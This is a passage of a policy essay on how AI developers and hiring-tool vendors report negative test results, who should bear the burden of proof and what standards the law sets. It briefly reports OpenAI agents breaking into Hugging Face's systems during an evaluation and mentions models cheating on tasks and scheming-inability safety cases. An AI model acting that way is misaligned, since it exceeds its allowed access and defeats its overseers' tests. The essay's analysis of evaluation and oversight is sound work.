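The HireVue audit did this too. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little to assess. In an analysis prompted by the audit, the company found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap. This may not have helped the candidates, since a human reviewer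 might have been more generous than the software. But although the audit's method was weak, the company probably wouldn't have looked for the difference without it.

Dismissing good results could also discourage companies from commissioning tests. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers often advise against hiring her because, if she found a problem the company couldn't fix, it would lose "plausible deniability". If critics treat every good result as a publicity stunt, a company facing that risk has nothing to gain from an audit, and its safest course is not to commission one. Kahn made a similar point when he called HireVue's audit an example for other businesses, whatever part public relations had played in it.

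That is a reason to give companies some credit for a negative finding, but not to give every company the same credit. If a narrow audit earned as much praise as a thorough one, a company would have no reason to pay for the thorough one. Readers can reward better testing only if they can tell how good the test was, and developers often leave out the details needed to judge that.

### What developers leave out

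In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine documents, dated from 2023 to May 2025, in which AI developers reported on their models. Only one result in all nine came with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. No result came with the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret it. The review is brief and doesn't cover any recent models, so it may not describe current practice.

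McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard, STREAM, to deal with such gaps, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria for reporting on benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. They cover the threat, the construction of the test, how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, the results, the comparison with humans and the interpretation. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement instead.

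Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. When Reed and colleagues scored the three reports, Claude Opus 4's at least partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's at most 5 of 19. Together, though, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another. No report included an example question or full details of elicitation.

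These omissions can change what a result seems to mean. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the humans had taken a harder version.)

OpenAI's o3 report contains a misleading negative finding. OpenAI gave o3 and the earlier model o1 a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio, the test's designer, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published only after the o3 report, but it could have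 warned that the easier version might hide an improvement.

It is unclear how widely developers have adopted STREAM. The standard came out in August 2025, after all three reports, so their scores are only a baseline for later comparisons. Full marks wouldn't show that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues note that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to discover the flaws.

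### How to report a negative finding

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each harm and model. For ten harms, that is 220 entries per model, and a developer in a hurry may not fill them in. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is more general. It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test, the method, the configuration of the system, the uncertainty and the limitations. The following nine items are a workable compromise between the two. The last two have no field in Kaur's template, though she calls for independent evaluation.

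1. **Harm category.** Name the harm and who might cause it. "Unsafe content" is too broad, because a result for insults says little about weapons.
2. **Unit.** Define one trial. It could be a prompt, a response or a whole campaign by a human expert.
3. **Trials.** Give the number of trials, and say how many are paraphrases or repeats of others.
4. **Events.** Give the exact number of harmful outcomes, counted in the same unit as the trials.
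5. **Upper bound.** Calculate the highest harm rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, and give a second figure that allows for related prompts.
6. **Elicitation effort.** Identify the version of the model, and say which safeguards were on, what tools it had, and how long skilled people spent trying to get past its refusals.
7. **Positive control.** Report how often the same test found the problem in a system known to have it. If the developer ran no control, it should say so.
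8. **Independence.** Say who ran the test, who paid, who chose the scope and who could block publication.
9. **Expiry.** Give a date after which nobody should rely on the result, and list the changes that would end it sooner, such as a new version of the model or a new tool.

For a bias audit, the event is a candidate's selection, and the developer reports a confidence interval for the impact ratio instead of an upper bound on a harm rate. The other items apply almost unchanged. If HireVue had completed the first and eighth items, it would have named early-career assessments in its announcement and disclosed who chose them.

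The developer should settle the first three items, and the largest harm rate it will accept, before the test begins. Otherwise it can wait for the results and pick the category or unit that makes them look best.

The next question is how strong a claim the numbers support. Kaur has a table for this, which gives the number of independent prompts, all without a harmful output, that each claim requires:

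| Claim | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds shift by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

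The rows about odds compare the harm rate at the top of the column with half that rate. A clean run of 520 prompts supports the first four claims for a harm rate of 1 in 100, but only the first claim for the rarer harms.

Kaur writes that a laboratory with this result may claim a tenfold shift towards safety if the harm has a base rate of 1%. This is easy to misuse, because a developer seldom knows the base rate and could pick the most favourable column. The developer should state both rates it is comparing. "Ten times stronger evidence of safety" leaves out that the comparison is between 1% and 0.5%, and some harms would be intolerable at either rate.

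Now take a typical announcement: "No harmful outputs were observed in 520 prompts." Most of the nine items are missing, so a rewrite has to assume some facts. Suppose the developer's own staff sent each of the 520 AdvBench prompts once, in English, to version 2.1 of a model with its usual safeguards on. They didn't try to get past its refusals and didn't run a positive control. A justified claim would be:

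> We sent each of the 520 AdvBench requests once to Version 2.1, with its usual safeguards on, and our grader judged none of the responses harmful. If the requests are independent, the rate of responses judged harmful for similar requests is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. If the requests come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the limit is about 1.9%. We did not try to bypass the safeguards, so the result does not cover determined attackers. We ran no positive control, so we do not know how many harmful responses our grader would miss. Our own staff chose, ran and graded the test. The result lapses after three months, or earlier if we change the model or its safeguards.

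The missing control also affects the numbers. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful responses, the limit rises from 0.57% to 0.57%/0.8, or about 0.7%. AdvBench mixes several kinds of harm, so the developer couldn't use this result to make a claim specifically about biological weapons. To do that, it would have to report how many of the 520 requests concerned biological weapons and calculate the limit from that number.

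Few journalists will print a whole paragraph, so the developer also needs a single sentence that stays true when quoted alone. It could write: "In our own test of version 2.1, none of 520 standard harmful requests got a harmful answer, but we did not test it against determined attackers." To add that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests would get a harmful answer, it would need to test 2,995 independent prompts and get no harmful answers.

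## Deciding who must prove what, and to what standard

A developer whose model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts can honestly report a harm rate below 0.57%, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough. That decision depends on the burden of proof, which sets who has to produce the evidence, how strong it has to be, and what happens if it is inconclusive.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must produce the evidence, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant goes free if the evidence falls short. Other rules settle these three points differently. New York City requires employers to obtain an audit of their hiring tools, but it sets no standard and lets them keep using a tool whatever the result. Anthropic ran its own tests of Claude Opus 4 and, when the results were inconclusive, released the model with stricter safeguards. A rule that puts the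 burden of proof on developers may therefore still demand little of them if the standard is low or if unclear evidence allows a release.

### Why developers should produce the evidence

Some people who work on capability evaluations would let a company release a model as long as outside testers found nothing wrong with it. The testers then have to prove that the model is dangerous, so anything that weakens their test, such as a tight deadline or limited access to the model, helps the company.

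In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose the reverse. A regulator would set a threshold for each kind of risk, and a developer would have to show that its activities keep the risk below it. Some older industries already work this way. The designer of a nuclear reactor, for example, has to show that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Even that standard allows some risk of an accident. If 400 reactors only just met it, one of them would suffer core damage about every 25 years.

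Developers should produce the evidence partly because they already have most of it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers learn about a new model before anyone else, and that some of what they know is hard to share even when the law requires it. Frontier models are also built by only a few companies, which are well funded enough to afford the work.

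But developers also gain the most from a favourable result. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares the AI industry with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He advocates work on AI risk, and his comparison implies deliberate deceit, but developers can also mislead themselves. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that confirmation bias can weaken the arguments developers make about their own systems. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues separate producing the evidence from judging it. The developer writes the argument, an independent reviewer checks it, and a regulator or the company's board decides.

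Critics of biased systems have made similar proposals. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) propose that the law presume a high-risk model is unlawful until its developer shows that it is not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. Their later article, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), argues for this approach on the grounds that regulators have mostly relied on tools that take effect after harm occurs, which have left vulnerable people with little or no recourse for problems that developers could have foreseen.

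Malgieri and Pasquale are right to include accuracy, because a bias audit can omit any test of whether the tool works, as the audit of pymetrics did. A tool that chose applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 but be useless to employers.

The same burden could be too heavy for a small employer, which may have too few applicants to certify even a fair tool. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that their standard may not yet be workable and would start with the largest firms' most troubling practices. The vendor of a hiring tool could also carry more of the burden, since it has more records than any one customer. However, a biased model for a particular job might not show up in the vendor's pooled figures.

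With general-purpose models, a developer's safety evidence may not cover its customers' use. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro applied to use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a customer acquires the model without that oversight and has to design and justify its own controls. The paper recommends that developers supply a safety justification with each model, as component suppliers do in other safety-critical markets. A true inability argument would be useful to customers because it doesn't depend on who oversees the model.

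### Safety cases as a form of proof

Under a safety case, a system is presumed unsafe. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptably low in a stated use, and showing that it followed approved procedures is not enough. Buhl and colleagues trace the method to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that design rules hadn't encouraged companies to assess their systems' safety thoroughly.

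*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains four kinds of safety argument using the analogy of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference, which for AI means relying on a credible AI adviser).

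Negative findings about capability mainly support inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues think these arguments are practical and can be strong, but not for very capable models. A system that could do half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capabilities, so its developer would have to prove that the safeguards work or that the model can be trusted.

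Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without most of the method. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because test flights didn't crash. AI safety cases tend to be written after development and to present a model as safe because the developer found no problems. Such a document can become "paper safety", an exercise that merely confirms what the company wanted to do.

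This is a fair criticism of any safety case built only on negative findings. But engineers understand why a wing holds, while AI developers mostly can't explain why a model behaves as it does, so they may be unable to make the same kind of argument. That lack of understanding is a reason for caution. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Parts of the shuttle had behaved in ways the design didn't predict, and Feynman wrote that avoiding catastrophe before didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe unless someone completely understood the problem.

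Clymer and colleagues also want outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, so that a regulator can hear both sides, as in a trial. They took the term from an inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which proposed risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on possible failures. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inquiry meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. An opposing argument may still be useful. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote opposing arguments, and their review cast doubt on how far anyone could rely on the safety case.

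Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is limited. Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies, although most practitioners believe in the method. Critics say it gives false assurance because good safety cases are hard to write and review.

### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much better evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

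Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to someone else. On this view, AI evaluators would report a likelihood ratio, and a regulator would judge how serious each kind of error would be.

This is a good division of labour, but evaluators can't keep values out of their own part entirely. In 2000 Heather Douglas discussed a dioxin study in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist classifying a borderline slide must choose whether to risk a false alarm or a missed cancer before anyone can calculate a probability. Evaluators make the same kind of choice when they score a borderline answer or a task on which the model cheated.

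Ordinary bias audits also rest on a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a disparity is treating a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who popularised the 20% figure, used this ratio to defend it. Applicants who might face a biased tool could reasonably want the ratio reversed.

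The costs can also go directly into a decision rule. Suppose a regulator has to allow or delay the release of a model that is either dangerous or acceptable. Let L be the cost ratio, meaning the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the model has a probability P of being dangerous, the expected cost of release is P × L and the expected cost of delay is 1 − P, both measured in needless delays. Release is justified if

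P × L ≤ 1 − P

Dividing both sides by L × (1 − P) gives

P / (1 − P) ≤ 1 / L

The left-hand side is the odds of danger after the test. These are the prior odds divided by the likelihood ratio in favour of "acceptable", so the test has to provide

required likelihood ratio = L × prior odds of danger

Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses this rule as 1 / (L × prior odds) because it inverts the likelihood ratio.

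If a mistaken release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the regulator starts with even odds, the required ratio is 100. Evidence that strong would reduce the probability of danger from 50% to just under 1%. If an acceptable model again has half the harm rate of a dangerous one, the regulator needs 915 independent trials without a harm when the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

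People who agree about the costs and the test may still disagree about the prior. With the cost ratio still at 100, the numbers become:

| Prior probability of danger | Required ratio | Trials at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 1,351 | 13,595 | 136,038 |
| 50% | 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 478 | 4,813 | 48,156 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 2 | 21 | 201 |

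Someone who starts at 1% needs hardly any testing, while someone who starts at 10% needs hundreds or thousands of trials. Anyone who starts below 1 in 101 would release the model without a test. These people could accept every figure in the same report and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Raising the prior from 10% to 90% multiplies the required ratio by 81 but less than triples the number of trials, because each clean trial multiplies the evidence already collected. Lowering the harm rate that counts as dangerous from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the number of trials by ten. A regulator and a developer who both have serious doubts about a model should therefore spend more time agreeing on the harm rate than on the prior.

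Running more trials cannot compensate for the chance that a test cannot detect the danger. A 1% chance of this caps the likelihood ratio at 100, so nobody who initially puts the probability of danger above 50% could accept the result as sufficient by itself.

The cost ratio also depends on whose costs count. Suppose a developer would bear the full cost of a delay but only a twentieth of the damage from a dangerous release. A ratio of 100 for society would then be only 5 for the developer. With even odds and a harm rate of 1 in 100, the developer would be satisfied after 320 clean trials instead of 915. So someone else should set the standard, even if the developer produces all the evidence. Google DeepMind has accepted part of this by saying that society should decide which harms count as severe, though its own safety case didn't define them.

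Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set the standard as a maximum probability. Their illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that create a major global security risk, and 1 in 10,000 for a widespread and significant increase in discrimination. They don't specify a period, and 1 in 100,000 a year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 over a model's lifetime. Buhl and colleagues do specify a period in their sketch, which limits the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million a year.

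Capability tests alone could rarely meet such thresholds. Lowering a prior of 1% to 1 in 100,000 takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, so the chance that the test misses a dangerous capability would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,000. Wasil and colleagues therefore also ask for evidence about how a model works internally and how the developer trained it. But they acknowledged in 2024 that studies of models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. If so, a developer probably could not have met the threshold at that time for any model that seriously worried the regulator.

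### Harms that nobody has observed

A critic might object that the rule can justify any restriction, because imagining a worse catastrophe can raise the cost ratio without limit. With a prior of 1% and a cost ratio of a billion, a developer would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 million, which no test could provide.

Arguments about the precautionary principle raise the same difficulty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, the lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't settle who must prove what. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong version would forbid every option, because inaction can also lead to disaster. For instance, delaying an AI model might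 also delay a treatment that it would have helped researchers find. European lawyers discuss a competing "innovation principle", and *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence* (Antunes, 2023) considers how the two principles should relate in rules on AI.

Regulators can avoid both extremes by requiring anyone who claims a danger to describe how it would happen and estimate the probability of each step, and by requiring the same of anyone who claims a large benefit from early release. Yampolskiy quotes the sceptic Michael Shermer, who argues that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. This is a good reason for a low prior, but not for a prior of zero. If a scenario has five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 3%. With a cost ratio of 100, the required likelihood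 ratio would still be 3.2. There may be other ways to reach the same disaster, so the total probability could be higher.

### When the evidence falls short

Developers can meet the burden of proof for common harms, because "proof" here means evidence that meets a standard, and a developer can easily run 915 independent prompts. Critics who say that this burden amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove that a capability is absent, are therefore wrong about these harms.

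The critics have a stronger case on rare and catastrophic harms. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance about future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Anyone who wants to put the burden of proof on the developers of those systems should acknowledge that this means asking them to wait until someone finds out how.

A developer may be able to release a model with extra safeguards instead of releasing it as usual or withholding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability, and activated the corresponding safeguards, without definitive evidence that they had reached that level. If safeguards would prevent 90% of the damage from a dangerous model, they would reduce a cost ratio from 100 to 10. With even odds and a harm rate of 1 in 100, the number of clean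 trials needed would fall from 915 to 458. But the developer would then have to show that the safeguards prevent 90% of the damage.

Delay also does harm, and regulators can err in either direction. Critics have accused the US Food and Drug Administration of approving a Covid vaccine too slowly and an Alzheimer's drug too quickly. The decision rule accounts for this, because greater harm from delay lowers the cost ratio, but regulators may still give delay too little weight. The public can often identify the people a bad product injured, but seldom the people an earlier release would have helped, so a regulator can protect its reputation by waiting. This bias would be easier to spot if regulators published, with each decision, their estimates of the harm from releasing a bad product and the harm from delaying a good one.

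Strict rules could also favour less careful developers. If a cautious company holds back a model and a reckless one releases an equally capable model three months later, the cautious company has prevented at most three months of harm. It may also have lost money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. This objection is serious for a rule that binds only volunteers, but weaker for a law that covers everyone who sells in a market, particularly while only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. Developers elsewhere may still escape such a law. Any company can claim to be the careful one, so a regulator should ask for evidence of that as well.

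### Documented harms and predicted ones

Some people think regulators should deal with harms that have already happened before turning to predicted ones. Yampolskiy lists this among the common objections to work on the risks of highly advanced AI. There are good arguments for this view. Documented harms are known to exist, regulators can measure whether a remedy works, and regulators who spend time on a hypothetical weapon have less time for people who are losing jobs now.

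*AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint statement by Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, rejects the choice as a false one. It supports a tiered licensing system for both general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. One licensing law could cover both, but the agency enforcing it would still have to decide where to assign its limited staff. Documented harms have a strong claim on money for remedies and enforcement, but no automatic priority when a regulator sets the burden of proof, because some catastrophes can't be documented until it is too late to prevent them.

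In the corrected pymetrics figures, 10.6% of the positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. If we use that rate as the prior for a similar tool, the odds of a problem are about 0.12. Under the decision rule, an employer should then demand evidence before using the tool if a mistaken use would be more than about eight times as bad as a needless delay. Otherwise, the employer could start using the tool and measure the results, provided it has enough applicants to detect a disparity.

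That approach is reasonable only if someone measures the results, stops using a biased tool and compensates the people it rejected. Antunes argues that Europe needs compensation funds for injuries from high-risk AI, and such funds could help with the last step. Without these steps, the harm is reversible only in theory, because rejected applicants rarely learn why a tool turned them down and a lost year of work is hard to restore. Mistakes then do more harm, which strengthens Malgieri and Pasquale's case for justification in advance.

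Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but considers a mistaken release 10,000 times as bad as a needless delay. The required ratio is about 101, almost the same as with even odds and a cost ratio of 100. If the harm would appear in only 1 in 10,000 trials, evaluators would need about 92,300 clean trials and a test with less than a 1% chance of being unable to detect the harm. They couldn't plan to measure the damage after release and correct the mistake, because the first clear evidence might be an attack. If they can't meet the standard, the developer should limit who may use the model and keep it on its own servers, where it can still restrict access. If that would still be too risky, it shouldn't release the model at all.

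## How existing law and company policies place the burden

Laws and company policies each place the burden of proof on someone, though few mention likelihood ratios. Under US discrimination law, someone usually has to prove a harm after it happens, while drug law requires manufacturers to prove safety before they sell a drug. The rules for frontier AI fall between these, and most let developers judge their own evidence.

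### Disparate impact under Title VII

A claimant who alleges disparate impact under Title VII doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The statute sets out three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
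3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

At each step, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not, and loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced. In the EEOC's example, a personality test advanced 60% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants. That gap is statistically significant (z = 3.1), so the claimants would probably get past the first step. The employer might then produce a study of whether people with higher scores do better at the job. If the study is too small to establish this, the employer loses, even though nobody has proved that the test is useless.

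This hasn't always been the rule. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the worker had to disprove the employer's justification, so an inconclusive study would have let the employer keep using the personality test. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991.

Inconclusive evidence at the first step still favours the employer. An applicant may not know that software scored the application. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* cites experts who give this as one reason for the small number of lawsuits. The third step is also hard for an applicant, because training several versions of the vendor's model and comparing their disparities requires the vendor's data.

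In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and private claimants can still sue. But a lawyer on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the law firm Duane Morris' podcast, described the order as "outlawing" the theory, at least in the EEOC's own actions, and that is close to the practical effect.

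The retreat makes the first step harder. The EEOC can demand records from an employer while it investigates a charge, but a private claimant usually has to file a lawsuit, and often defeat a motion to dismiss, before getting any data.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest private case over AI hiring tools shows how much it matters who holds the data. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023, and in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC backed him at that stage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the EEOC cited guidance on adverse impact that it later deleted.

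In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* quotes her view that their claims will "rise and fall together" because they share one question, whether the software has a disparate impact on older applicants. In March 2026 she also rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software is biased.

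The age claim also differs from a Title VII claim in that an employer can defend a practice by proving that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier than proving business necessity under Title VII, and the claimant can't rebut that defense by proposing a less discriminatory alternative.

In September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability as well. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's argument that each customer turns on and configures the features itself, so a court could only judge the software job by job. The pymetrics data partly support this, because pooling jobs can hide a disparity or create one. But the researchers tested 772 positions separately with the same method, so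 differences between jobs don't rule out a common analysis if the records exist.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Among the employers in the claimants' declarations, 112 had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. A rejection by a Workday customer is therefore weak evidence that the AI was responsible. The AI could still have made a difference, because a biased tool would change how often older people are rejected, which the declarations don't measure.

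The most serious gap is the missing data on age. According to Workday, the claimants' expert didn't analyse age because the records they obtained don't include it. The 15,000 claimants know their own ages, but to prove a disparity they also need the ages of other applicants, including those who advanced. Without that data the evidence is inconclusive, which counts against the claimants.

Workday denies the claims and says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. It also says its technology uses only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. A tool that ignores those traits can still disadvantage a group through something correlated with them, so this defence doesn't fully answer a disparate impact claim. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software penalises gaps in employment, which can result from illness.

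On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear the claimants' motion to certify the classes and Workday's motion to break up the age group. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) explains that if she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually. Few people could afford the statistical analysis for a case about one rejected application.

In Europe, more of the assessment will happen before a system is sold. Cen and Alur list the EU AI Act among the laws that require an assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market. Hiring tools count as high-risk, and the provider may often do the assessment itself.

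### Drug approval

The United States has required drug companies to produce evidence of safety since 1938, when Congress passed a law after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. Under that law, however, a company could sell a drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

The thalidomide case showed how fragile this was. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the US market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the review period. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

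The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments changed the default, so that a company could sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it. They also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The agency applied the new standard to drugs it had let through since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

The statute is unusually clear that the FDA must refuse a drug when the evidence is inconclusive, whether because the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or because the agency has "insufficient information" to decide. For effectiveness, the FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring a useless drug, only about one useless drug in 1,600 would succeed in both.

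Some rare side effects are still undiscovered when a drug is approved. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction's true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 under the rule of three. Companies therefore have to keep reporting adverse events after approval, and the FDA can withdraw a drug.

The drug analogy fits narrow AI tools best. A hiring model, like a drug, has a stated purpose, and its vendor could test whether the model predicts good work. A general-purpose model has no single purpose against which a regulator could weigh its risks. Patients in a trial also resemble later patients fairly well, whereas people attacking a model look for whatever its testers missed. The drug a company sells is the same one it tested, while AI developers keep updating their models and giving them new tools.

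An AI model can also be dangerous before it is on sale. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Drug law addresses the equivalent danger by requiring a company to get the FDA's clearance before it tests a new drug on people. Rules that apply only when a developer releases a model don't require clearance before testing.

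Some AI executives want a system closer to drug approval. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry-funded standards body under US government oversight. Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the review before selling in the US. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. That wording doesn't specify whether a model could go on sale if the agency failed to act, as a drug could before 1962.

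A regulator can also demand proof without saying what would count as proof. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the US government had in effect begun to license frontier models, but that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The essay, by a former White House official, predicted that the answer would be "no" every time until there was a standard. That may have been too pessimistic, since officials can approve a model without a written rule, but developers still can't plan their tests around an unstated standard.

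### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires the developer to identify the serious risks, evaluate the model, and decide whether each risk is acceptable under criteria it has set and justified beforehand. The developer may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".

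That wording puts the burden on the developer. It requires a positive conclusion, so a poor test that finds nothing isn't enough. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that its evaluators didn't elicit everything the model can do. If it can't find qualified outside evaluators, it must count that as another source of uncertainty.

However, the developer writes the criteria and decides whether it has met them. It sends a report to the EU's AI Office, which can question the reasoning, but the developer can release the model without the Office's approval. A developer with lenient criteria could therefore satisfy the Code's default rule with fairly weak evidence until the AI Office challenged it.

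Companies also have to decide which models the rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian requirements, applies its risk process to released models. It covers models used internally only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight.

### Illinois and the audit of a developer's own policy

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor will examine the developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Wilson Sonsini describe an audit of compliance with the Act's requirements for safety frameworks, the policies explaining how developers assess and manage catastrophic risks.

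Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations". The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since an auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework has to read its risk assessments, but reading them isn't the same as testing the model. The other firms' descriptions suggest a compliance audit, so an auditor's approval won't necessarily mean that an independent team tried and failed to elicit a dangerous capability.

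Such an audit could still catch a developer that skipped a promised test or misreported the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the fee can't depend on the findings. These are better terms than most auditors of hiring tools have had. The audit's main weakness is the same as in the first pymetrics audit, where the auditors confirmed that the company ran its own check properly but didn't ask whether it was the right check. If a developer's framework sets a threshold too high, the developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

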